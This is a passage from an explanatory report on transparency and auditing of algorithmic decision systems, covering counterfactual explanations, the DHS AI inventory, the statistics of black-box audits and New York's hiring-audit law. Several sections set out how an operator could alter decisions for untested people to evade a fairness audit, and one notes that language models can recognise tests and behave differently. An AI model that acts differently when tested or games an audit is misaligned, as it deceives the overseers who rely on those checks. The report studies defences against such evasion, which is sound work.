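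The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach its result. The explanation had to be clear enough for her to contest the decision, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. But it could be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers. The agency could not make that judgment itself, a restriction that Cofone and Strandburg also recommend.

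A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. For example, an immigration service might tell an applicant that it would have granted her a permit if she had more money in the bank. This is easy to understand, and the service can produce it without revealing its model. But it also gives people what they need to game the system, because it identifies a change that would work.

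In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk worries instead that counterfactuals give the state more power over people's lives. A counterfactual doesn't show whether the rule is sensible, so the applicant must either follow it or accept the refusal. There may be many ways to reverse a decision, and whoever designs the explanation chooses which to mention. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose software tells parents what they must do to keep their child. If it told them to move house, they would feel forced to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

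Pamuk would make governments justify the whole system in language the public can understand, including how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for it. In 2025 the US State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and it reportedly cancelled 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. A counterfactual explanation might tell one student which post to delete, but it wouldn't help the public decide whether the government should be cancelling visas on this basis.

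### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Many systems advise an official who can overrule them. An official who can see how the system reached its result seems likely to catch more of its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through a website for small paid tasks.

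In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. About a fifth worked without help. The others saw a computer model's prediction for each apartment, in one of four randomly assigned presentations. The model used either two or eight facts about the apartment, and its formula was either visible or hidden. All four versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

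After practising on ten apartments, people saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw a model that used two facts, with its formula shown, were the best at guessing the predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw a version that used eight facts and hid the formula. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better if they had accepted the model's prediction.

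The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the formula's mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the prediction by similar amounts, but those who saw the formula estimated the price less accurately. People who had no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

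A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave very similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments had, although comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing random groups within one. In the fourth, some people saw a warning that certain apartments were unusual. Seeing the formula again made people less likely to correct the model's mistakes when there was no warning, but made almost no difference when there was one.

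Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the visible formula gave them so much to look at. The participants were not professional valuers, and an experienced loan officer might do better. But the model was a short sum, much simpler than most scoring systems. Having officials reach a view before they see the score, and flagging unusual cases, would probably help them catch more errors than showing them the formula.

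The explanations in these experiments were at least true, unlike the false reasons that slightly misled the auditor in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

### Too much information and too little power

A member of the public has less time than a paid participant and far more to read. Perel and Elkin-Koren's complaint that there is too much information applies even to short summaries. Someone who spent ten minutes on each entry in a register of 200 systems would need more than 33 hours to read it once, and would have to read it again when the operator updated it.

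Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without knowing*, three of which concern understanding. People may see a system without understanding how it works, even its designers may be unable to explain it, and the system may change after the disclosure. Better summaries and more frequent updates can reduce these problems.

Two other problems are about power, and better summaries don't solve them. Disclosure achieves little if an operator can ignore the people who read it. It also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information by themselves. A tenant who discovers that a landlord's screening software is unreliable still needs somewhere to live and may have to apply anyway.

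Some people can also use disclosure to their advantage. An operator can hide a damaging fact among thousands of harmless ones, and a profession can control who counts as qualified to examine a system. Pamuk similarly argues that technical disclosures mainly empower experts from private companies, on whom everyone else must then rely.

The remaining three limits are about the effects of publication. Publication can expose vulnerable people to harm, it doesn't reliably create trust, and debates about it tend to present a false choice between complete secrecy and complete openness. Cofone and Strandburg instead propose different disclosures for the people judged, the wider public and commercial rivals.

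### The Homeland Security inventory

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, shows how little a public register can reveal. US law requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, sets the detailed rules. The Office classes a use as high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. These uses need safeguards such as pre-launch testing, monitoring and a way to appeal, and the Office told agencies to stop any that lacked them by April 3, 2026.

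The Department of Homeland Security published its AI inventory on January 28, 2026, listing more than 200 uses deployed or in development, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026). Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the most common purpose. The inventory lacked information on safeguards for some high-impact uses, and the department mostly filled these gaps in July, months after the deadline. But FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found some odd changes in the July version.

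| Tool | Change in July 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on travellers' own phones | No longer high-impact, and earlier details of safeguards deleted | None |
| Visa records search with facial recognition | No longer high-impact | Output is not a principal basis for decisions |
| Licence plate tracking | Moved back to a pilot, and all safeguard entries deleted | None |
| Live translation, used in immigration interviews | Now listed as in use, with a start date of June 2025 | None needed, but the tool had been running for about a year |
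| Airport screening tool | Raised to high-impact, with safeguards described | None |

The high-impact label determines which safeguards the department must apply. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the department for avoiding the label on the grounds that a human reviews the output. The apartment experiments support her criticism. Participants were free to ignore the model, but its inflated predictions still raised their estimates for the unusual apartments.

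Complete entries can also contain very little information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), ICE's entry states that monitoring for harm to people's rights is sufficient, but gives no results or error rate. The entry also states that ICE doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. Someone the app misidentified would learn from the inventory that the tool exists, but almost nothing that would help them challenge the result.

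Wilkinson reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (October 2026) that the new policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses.

### What overseers did with the inventories

Defenders of disclosure reply that most people never need to read the disclosed information, as long as a few journalists, lawyers or legislators do. For example, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates US federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories of their AI uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that 15 of them contained incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and other agencies to correct their inventories. DHS issued a new version in March 2024, but GAO found that gaps remained. In a separate review, GAO found that one of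 the two cybersecurity uses on DHS's list wasn't AI.

The list grew from 67 uses in 2023 to 158 active ones in a later edition, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. In February 2026, GAO found that the latest inventory contained the required information. This suggests that an overseer with access to published records, and enough staff to read them, can get an agency to publish more. But the improvement took over two years, and GAO's finding did not cover whether the systems were accurate or how they affected people. ICE later retired a score it had used since 2019 to predict which immigrants might abscond, but it is unclear whether disclosure influenced that decision.

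Lawsuits have revealed uses of AI that the inventory left out. Three advocacy groups sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. According to Lawfare, the documents they obtained show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes how other litigants used the Act to obtain a computer model that the Environmental Protection Agency used to set greenhouse gas policy. The essay also warns that the Act often fails when a private vendor controls the software or claims it as a trade secret. This gap is serious because vendors supplied nearly half of the 157 federal uses of AI in a study the essay cites.

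Talbert accepts that regulators may fail to act, but would strengthen them rather than publish more about how systems decide. That is reasonable for a cut-off score that thousands of applicants could exploit. It is less convincing for facts that nobody can game, such as whether an agency has tested a tool. Because the January version was public, FedScoop could report that the department had deleted its safeguard entries. If the department had sent both versions only to its regulator, the public would have had to rely on the regulator to notice and object.

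## What a limited number of tests can certify

Auditors can test a system themselves instead of relying on the operator's description of it. But they can run only a limited number of tests, called the audit budget, and must infer from those how the system treats everyone else. Even if the operator is honest, the tested cases may be unrepresentative by chance. And if the system changes after the audit, even an accurate result may no longer apply.

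### The steps of a black-box audit

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's software treats groups A and B equally. With black-box access, the auditor would take five steps:

1. Choose the cases, for example by drawing real applications at random from each group.
2. Submit them to the system.
3. Record whether the system accepts or rejects each one.
4. Compute a measure, such as the demographic parity gap.
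5. Compare the result with a standard, such as a maximum gap of 0.05, and pass or fail the system.

How an auditor chooses test applications matters as much as the calculations based on them. Tests with invented applications show only how the system treats those applications, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect the result.

### Sampling error

Assume first that the operator is honest and that the audited system is the one it uses. As in the earlier example, the system accepts 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, a true gap of 0.10. A random sample will rarely show exactly these rates. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a demographic parity gap, it is:

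standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n_A + b(1 − b)/n_B)

Here a and b are the two acceptance rates, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people tested in each group. With 100 people from each group:

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) = √0.0049 = 0.07

About 95% of samples give a gap within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap, so the margin of error is about 0.14. An auditor who observes a gap of 0.10 therefore can't rule out a true gap of zero. The table shows how the margin shrinks with larger samples.

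| People tested per group | 95% margin | Range around an observed gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

With 100 people per group, the auditor would fail to detect this real gap about seven times in ten. So a report of "no significant difference" may mean only that the sample was too small.

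Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Yan and Zhang (2022) explain in *Active Fairness Auditing* that an auditor using random sampling needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² to estimate the gap to within an error of ε. In the lender's case, a margin of 0.01 would take about 18,800 people per group.

A standard can also fall within an audit's margin of error. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, the impact ratio should be at least 0.80. The lender's true ratio of 0.83 meets that standard. But if an auditor sampled 1,000 people per group and found this ratio, the 95% range would be about 0.77 to 0.90, so the auditor couldn't be confident that the lender met the standard.

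### Rare harms

A gap between groups shows up in ordinary decisions, but some serious failures are rare. Suppose a benefits system wrongly cuts off one claimant in 1,000. The chance that an auditor tests 3,000 random claimants and sees no such failure is:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

At the usual 95% confidence, a system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that makes two million decisions a year would wrongly cut off 2,000 people. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/n, so an auditor would need about 300,000 such tests to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000.

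The calculation assumes that the auditor draws cases at random from the people the system will judge. An auditor could instead look for failures by testing unusual combinations of income, age and family circumstances. This may find a failure much sooner, but if it finds none, the auditor can't calculate a maximum failure rate from the result.

Without further assumptions, a limited number of black-box tests can't prove that a system never fails (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*; Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*). Reading the code isn't a universal alternative, because of Rice's theorem.

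### Small groups and changing populations

A large audit may still contain few people from a small group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 2,000 will include about 40 of its members. With the lender's acceptance rates, the margin for the gap between this group and everyone else is about 0.16. Testing another 2,000 people from the majority would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 40 people in the small group. The auditor would do better to choose a fixed number of people from each group.

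Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands produce 40 subgroups, which leaves an average of 50 people in each from a sample of 2,000. If the auditor compares every subgroup with the rest at the 95% level, about two comparisons will show an apparent difference by chance even if the system treats everyone alike. A stricter test would give fewer false alarms but miss more real differences. Choosing cases more carefully helps only to a limited extent. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that comparisons across several groups require a minimum number of queries, even if the auditor uses earlier answers to choose each query and the operator is honest.

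The result also depends on who applies. Suppose the lender's software accepts 80% of applicants with a permanent job and 30% of those without one, in either group. At the time of the audit, 60% of applicants from A and 40% from B have a permanent job, which produces the acceptance rates of 0.60 and 0.50. If layoffs then reduce the share of B's applicants with a permanent job to 20%, B's acceptance rate falls to 0.40 and the gap doubles to 0.20, although nobody has changed the software.

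Auditors who test different populations can reach very different conclusions about the same system. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 honest auditors, each using a separate collection of online comments to test a language model that labels comments as toxic. The middle 90% of their estimates of the fairness gap spanned 0.14 when the collections were similar and 1.81 when they differed greatly, which is almost the whole possible range from −1 to 1. Many auditors with greatly differing collections found a gap in the wrong direction.

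### When the deployed system may differ

Operators update their systems for many reasons, and an auditor may not know when they do. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Language models can also recognise a test, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). They may then behave differently than in normal use.

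An auditor can keep the tested cases and submit them again later. If the answers have changed, so has the system. But if they are the same, the system may still have changed its decisions about people the auditor never tested. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much the demographic parity gap could grow in this way. In the worst case, the increase is at least:

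(N − B)/s_max

The three quantities are:

- N is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other group.
- B is the audit budget.
- s_max is the number of people in the larger group.

If B is larger than N, the formula gives a minimum increase of zero.

Suppose each group has 500 applicants, and the lender accepts 300 from A and 250 from B. Group A has 200 rejected applicants and group B has 250 accepted ones, so N is 450. With a budget of 100 tests:

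(450 − 100)/500 = 0.70

The gap could therefore grow from 0.10 to 0.80. Because the groups are equal in size, this increase of 0.70 is the exact worst case for an auditor who chooses the best possible cases to test. To limit the increase to 0.05, the auditor would have to test 425 of the 1,000 applicants.

Even this result relies on the favorable assumption that all 100 tests fall among the 450 people who matter. An auditor doesn't know whom the system will reject before testing it. A random sample of 100 would include about 45 of those 450 on average, and an increase of 0.81 would then be possible.

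Testing only those people would also give a very inaccurate estimate of the current gap, because the sample would contain no accepted applicants from A and no rejected ones from B. So Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor who must test equal numbers from each group and estimate the gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the possible increase in this example rises from 0.70 to 0.785. An auditor with a fixed budget must compromise between measuring the system as it is and limiting how much it can change.

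### Why experiments find smaller effects

The formula describes a worst case. It assumes a single audit with no later monitoring, and an operator that wants the largest possible gap, has unlimited computing power and can give any untested person any decision. A real lender would have strong reasons not to maximize the gap. To reach 0.80, it would have to accept nearly everyone from group A, including people it expected to default, and reject most of the creditworthy applicants from group B.

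Many models also can't change one decision without changing others. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each of an applicant's details by a fixed weight and adds the results. Changing a weight to reject one person affects everyone with similar details, including people the auditor has tested. Each test therefore restricts what the system can do in untested cases.

Verma and colleagues tested logistic regression on data about students' performance, German borrowers, and American defendants scored by COMPAS. They also tested a small neural network on the student data. In every case, the gap could grow by much less than the worst-case formula allows. On the COMPAS data, about 50 tests left the gap very little room to grow. On the student data, testing cases close to the line between acceptance and rejection restricted the system more than testing random cases, especially for the neural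 network.

These results are less reassuring for larger models. Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, no method of choosing test cases narrows the range of possible gaps more than random sampling does. With such a model, an auditor can't learn anything about one person's decision from another's. In the example with 1,000 applicants, 100 tests would narrow the range of possible gaps only from 2 to 1.8. Godinot and colleagues also found, in experiments on common models for spreadsheet-like data, that more flexible models are harder to audit reliably.

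### Defences based on what the auditor knows

Limiting the kinds of model the operator may use is one way to make tests more informative. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender accepts everyone at or above a single cut-off score between 1 and 1,000. The auditor could find the cut-off in about ten tests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. If the lender later moved the cut-off, the answer to at least one of those tests would change. About ten tests would therefore settle the decision for every applicant for as long as the lender used a single cut-off.

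Yan and Zhang generalise this idea. They call an audit manipulation-proof to within ε if every permitted model that gives the same answers on all the tested cases has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. The auditor must know which family of models the operator uses and what the population looks like, and the operator must stay within that family.

The method that requires the fewest tests is too slow to compute in practice. Yan and Zhang offer a faster one that needs somewhat more tests, but it requires repeatedly training models of the same kind as the operator's. According to Godinot and colleagues, it has been tried only on linear models with small datasets and would take too much computing to use on large models. Regulators therefore have another reason to prefer a simple model where it performs as well as a complex one, because a small number of tests can establish much more about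 it.

An auditor can also use independent knowledge of the right answers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, propose that the auditor label a set of cases with the correct decisions and count how often the system's answers disagree. Too many disagreements suggest that the answers don't come from the system that serves real users. The researchers prove that this comparison gives no protection if the operator knows the auditor's data, so the auditor must keep the data secret.

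The main difficulty is deciding how many wrong answers an auditor should tolerate. In the experiments, models whose operators answered honestly were wrong in roughly 10 to 20% of cases, so an auditor who tolerated fewer errors would wrongly accuse honest operators. But the more errors the auditor tolerates, the more unequal treatment could go undetected. In the mathematical model, the auditor has no chance of detecting false answers if the correct labels show no gap between groups, because a set of answers without a gap then looks entirely plausible.

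Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried audits of 100 to 5,000 cases on two tasks with celebrity photographs and on two models that predicted employment from US census data. More tests eliminated the undetectable unfairness only for recognising whether someone in a photo was smiling. In the other three settings, some remained even in large audits. The defence works best when the right answer is clear and good models rarely get it wrong. It suits lending poorly, because even an excellent model can't predict with certainty who will repay.

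### Hidden tests and shared audits

Another defence is to hide which cases the auditor is using. This matters because an audit's result can depend on very few answers. In an audit of 200 people from each group, two answers can change the gap between the groups by 0.01.

Godinot and colleagues propose a procedure they call an oblivious audit. The auditor and the operator first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The system decides all of them, and the operator commits to the answers cryptographically, so the auditor could detect any later change. The auditor then looks up the answers to a random selection of cases, using a technique called private information retrieval to prevent the operator from learning which ones. The auditor learns no more about the system than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which helps protect the operator's trade secrets.

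Some of the selected cases are verification cases, for which the auditor already has a trustworthy answer from human reviewers or the operator's public service. To hide unequal treatment, the operator would have to falsify answers throughout the candidate set, so a verification case would be more likely to reveal the falsification.

The table shows the calculated chance of detection with 50 verification cases if an operator tried to conceal half the gap between two groups. In each case, the auditor looked up half of the candidate answers.

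| Data and characteristic compared | True gap | Smaller group's share | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card customers, marital status | 0.009 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, language | 0.008 | 8% | 2% | 3% |

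Hiding the cases nearly doubles the chance of detection in the last three rows, but the chance remains low. Small gaps are hard to protect because they depend on few answers, and small groups make this worse. Godinot and colleagues recommend large candidate sets with enough people from every group.

The procedure requires little extra computing. Looking up one answer in a one-gigabyte database took about a tenth of a second. But the operator has to cooperate, so a regulator would need the power to require it. The candidates must also resemble the people the system judges, or a pass will reveal little about how the system treats them. And a commitment fixes the answers but doesn't prove that the deployed system produced them, which requires a separate kind of proof.

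A single auditor may struggle to assemble a representative set of cases because medical records and job applications are confidential, and a hospital or employer has only its own. Biswas and colleagues designed a way for several auditors to share the work without sharing the records. Each auditor tests the decision system with its own cases and reports only four numbers: for each of two groups, how many people it tested and how many of them received a favourable decision.

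The auditors add up these numbers rather than averaging their separate results. Suppose the system accepts 1 of the 10 people from group B tested by one auditor, and 99 of the 190 tested by another. The two acceptance rates average 31%, but the system accepted 100 of the 200 people, or 50%. Adding the counts gives the same result as a single audit of all the cases.

Sharing creates a new problem, because a participant might secretly work for the operator and report false numbers. The others can't check the underlying cases, and they can't simply discard unusual results, since an honest auditor may serve an unusual population. Biswas and colleagues instead have everyone test in rounds, and compare each auditor's new results with the same auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor who draws from a fixed collection should get similar results each time, apart from chance. If S is the largest deviation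 from the earlier results, in standard errors, the new results receive a weight of:

1/(1 + S)²

Results that match the auditor's past exactly count in full, while a deviation of three standard errors reduces their weight to one-sixteenth.

In experiments with two language models and two datasets, this reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average, compared with no defence. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small error could change the verdict.

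The experiments depended on several conditions that a regulator would have to establish. The organiser must approve and identify every auditor, and the honest auditors' cases must together represent the population. The design also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the operator treats audit queries like any other query. The last condition is easier to meet when the cases come from ordinary hospitals or employers, but sharing the work among auditors doesn't guarantee it.

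### Whether black-box access is enough

All of these methods judge a system by its answers. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should often see much more. Besides black-box and white-box access, they describe grey-box access, which reveals some of the system's workings, and outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the operator built and uses the system, such as training data, documentation and the operator's own test results.

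They make five criticisms of black-box audits:

1. Auditors can test too few inputs to understand the system in general.
2. They can't examine its parts separately.
3. Their choice of tests may produce misleading results.
4. Their explanations of individual decisions are often unreliable.
5. Their findings give little guidance on how to fix a problem.

White-box access would let auditors trace a failure to a part of the model, or use its internal calculations to find inputs likely to make it fail. It might also provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, to test whether a language model adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users, an auditor with black-box access can only compare examples, while one with white-box access could check whether the model's internal state contains any trace of the user's politics. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for treating the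 two kinds of user differently. Access to training data is also useful, because researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful content and child abuse material that others had overlooked.

Cathy O'Neil, the auditor who writes the blog mathbabe, rejects all five criticisms. She answers the first by saying that she works from full historical records. She accepts that black-box audits don't separate a system's parts or show how to fix it, but she doesn't think auditors should do either. Their job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She regards explanations of algorithms as almost always nonsense, so she would test for harm to people instead. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its underlying reasoning doesn't matter to her.

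Part of this dispute comes from different uses of the term "black box". Casper and colleagues use it to mean submitting inputs and observing outputs. A complete history of real decisions is additional information about the system's use, which fits their description of outside-the-box access. O'Neil's method therefore shows that auditors can learn a lot without seeing the model if they have the operator's records, but it doesn't show that input and output tests alone are enough.

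Such records remove the sampling error about the past. If 100 people from each group applied last year and the lender accepted 60 and 50, a complete and accurate record establishes that the year's gap in acceptance rates was exactly 0.10. But if the auditor asks whether the system would favour group A among similar applicants next year, the margin of 0.14 still applies. A new system has no history, and past decisions don't limit what an updated system may do.

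The two sides also have different systems in mind. O'Neil's example is harm to Black patients from a healthcare algorithm, where the auditor can define the groups and the harm in advance. Many of Casper and colleagues' examples concern large language models, which accept almost any text as input and may fail in ways nobody has thought to measure. A test for unequal treatment of known groups can work well in O'Neil's case but miss a rare, unfamiliar failure in a language model.

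They disagree more deeply about whether good results are enough when the reasoning behind them may be bad. Casper and colleagues worry that a system could pass a statistical test while its reasoning remained biased. This matters most when conditions change. For example, the lender's software could produce equal acceptance rates today only because the two groups happen to have similar jobs, and layoffs in one industry could then make the rates unequal. An auditor who knew how much the software relied on employment could warn of this in advance. O'Neil proposes constant monitoring, because systems change in unexpected ways even when people think they understand them. Monitoring would reveal the new gap in acceptance rates, but only after it had appeared.

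Access to the model helps only if auditors can interpret what they see, and the tools that Zhong and colleagues tested recovered even simple rules poorly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models is still an unsolved problem. The case for O'Neil's approach is therefore strongest when a system has a long record, the harms are common and the relevant groups are known. Casper and colleagues have a stronger case when the system is new or the possible failures are rare and severe, but an auditor with more access could still miss those failures.

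In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur would require black-box access as a minimum, because it provides direct evidence about the system and works for any type of model. They then ask when a particular audit needs more. They also say black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, but this is true only if auditors test the deployed system and it handles test cases the same way as real ones.

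Operators may object that wider access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze the model remotely without copying it, or work at the operator's premises under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They compare this with nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 experts from about 80 countries into sensitive facilities. They also propose that every audit report state what access the auditor had, so that readers don't mistake a pass based on a few hundred queries for a thorough inspection.

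## Audit laws in practice

Operators can usually refuse to be audited, but a law can require them to accept an audit. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city enacted it in late 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

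### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers private employers, employment agencies and city agencies that use an automated tool to assess people for jobs in New York City. Remote jobs count if they report mainly to an office there. The tool must use machine learning or a similar statistical method, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the city's rules say this happens when an employer does at least one of three things:

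1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose two companies buy the same CV-scoring program. The first gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one, because it weighs the score and the interview equally and never lets the score overrule the interviewer. If an applicant gets the same low score at both companies, the law protects them only at the first.

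A covered employer must have had the tool tested by an independent auditor within the past year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants can ask for a different kind of assessment, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500.

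The law sets no minimum impact ratio. A company whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies if it posts the figure, even if it doesn't fix the tool. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ones, and the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the local ones. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, is responsible only for the audits, postings and notices.

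### What the auditor calculates

If a tool decides which applicants advance, the auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial and ethnic group, and each combination of race and sex (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

When a tool only scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. But employers choose their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 52 from A and 48 from B score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 are from A and 6 from B, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the audit would not report it.

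The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers and several kinds of job, which can hide unequal treatment. For example, a tool might advance 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B for office jobs, and do the reverse for warehouse jobs. Both groups would then have a combined rate of 130 out of 200, giving a ratio of 1, even though the ratio for each kind of job is 0.63. This may be a problem in practice. According to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), a Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

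Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on only a few people, which chance can easily distort. But it also often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results. In the audits Wright and colleagues read, employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason.

The rules also leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can even exclude data from particular past periods, as long as the published summary mentions it.

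### How many employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues tested compliance in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. The list combined companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers the researchers had found in a pilot search for audits. 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their pages on two job sites, as an applicant might, for up to half an hour per employer.

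| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without vacancies there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample mostly represents companies that hire graduates for professional jobs, so other employers may behave differently. The sample may also make posting look more common than it was, because the list deliberately included employers from the pilot search.

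These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. If the students found nothing on an employer's website, the employer may be obeying the law because it doesn't use such a tool, or it may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where the students couldn't find them. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad audit result, which is illegal.

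Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that have posted an audit, but they don't know how many employers the law covers, so they can't calculate what share complies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed.

Even the posted documents were hard to use. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages when looking for a notice and 19 when looking for an audit. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits, and some of the others were privacy notices or diversity reports. None of the audits explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply, and applicants had no figures on how biased a human reviewer might be.

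### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had published an audit.

Of the 386 impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' earlier collection, only nine were below 0.80, the minimum under the four-fifths rule. But in Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. One reason for the difference is that a single audit can report dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

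The true ratios may be lower or higher than the published ones, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Such information was missing for some applicants in 83% of audits, and in several audits for more applicants than it was available for. Auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues work out how much they could matter. If x applicants didn't state their group, the true selection rate of any one group lies between two limits:

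selected/(applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x)/(applied + x)

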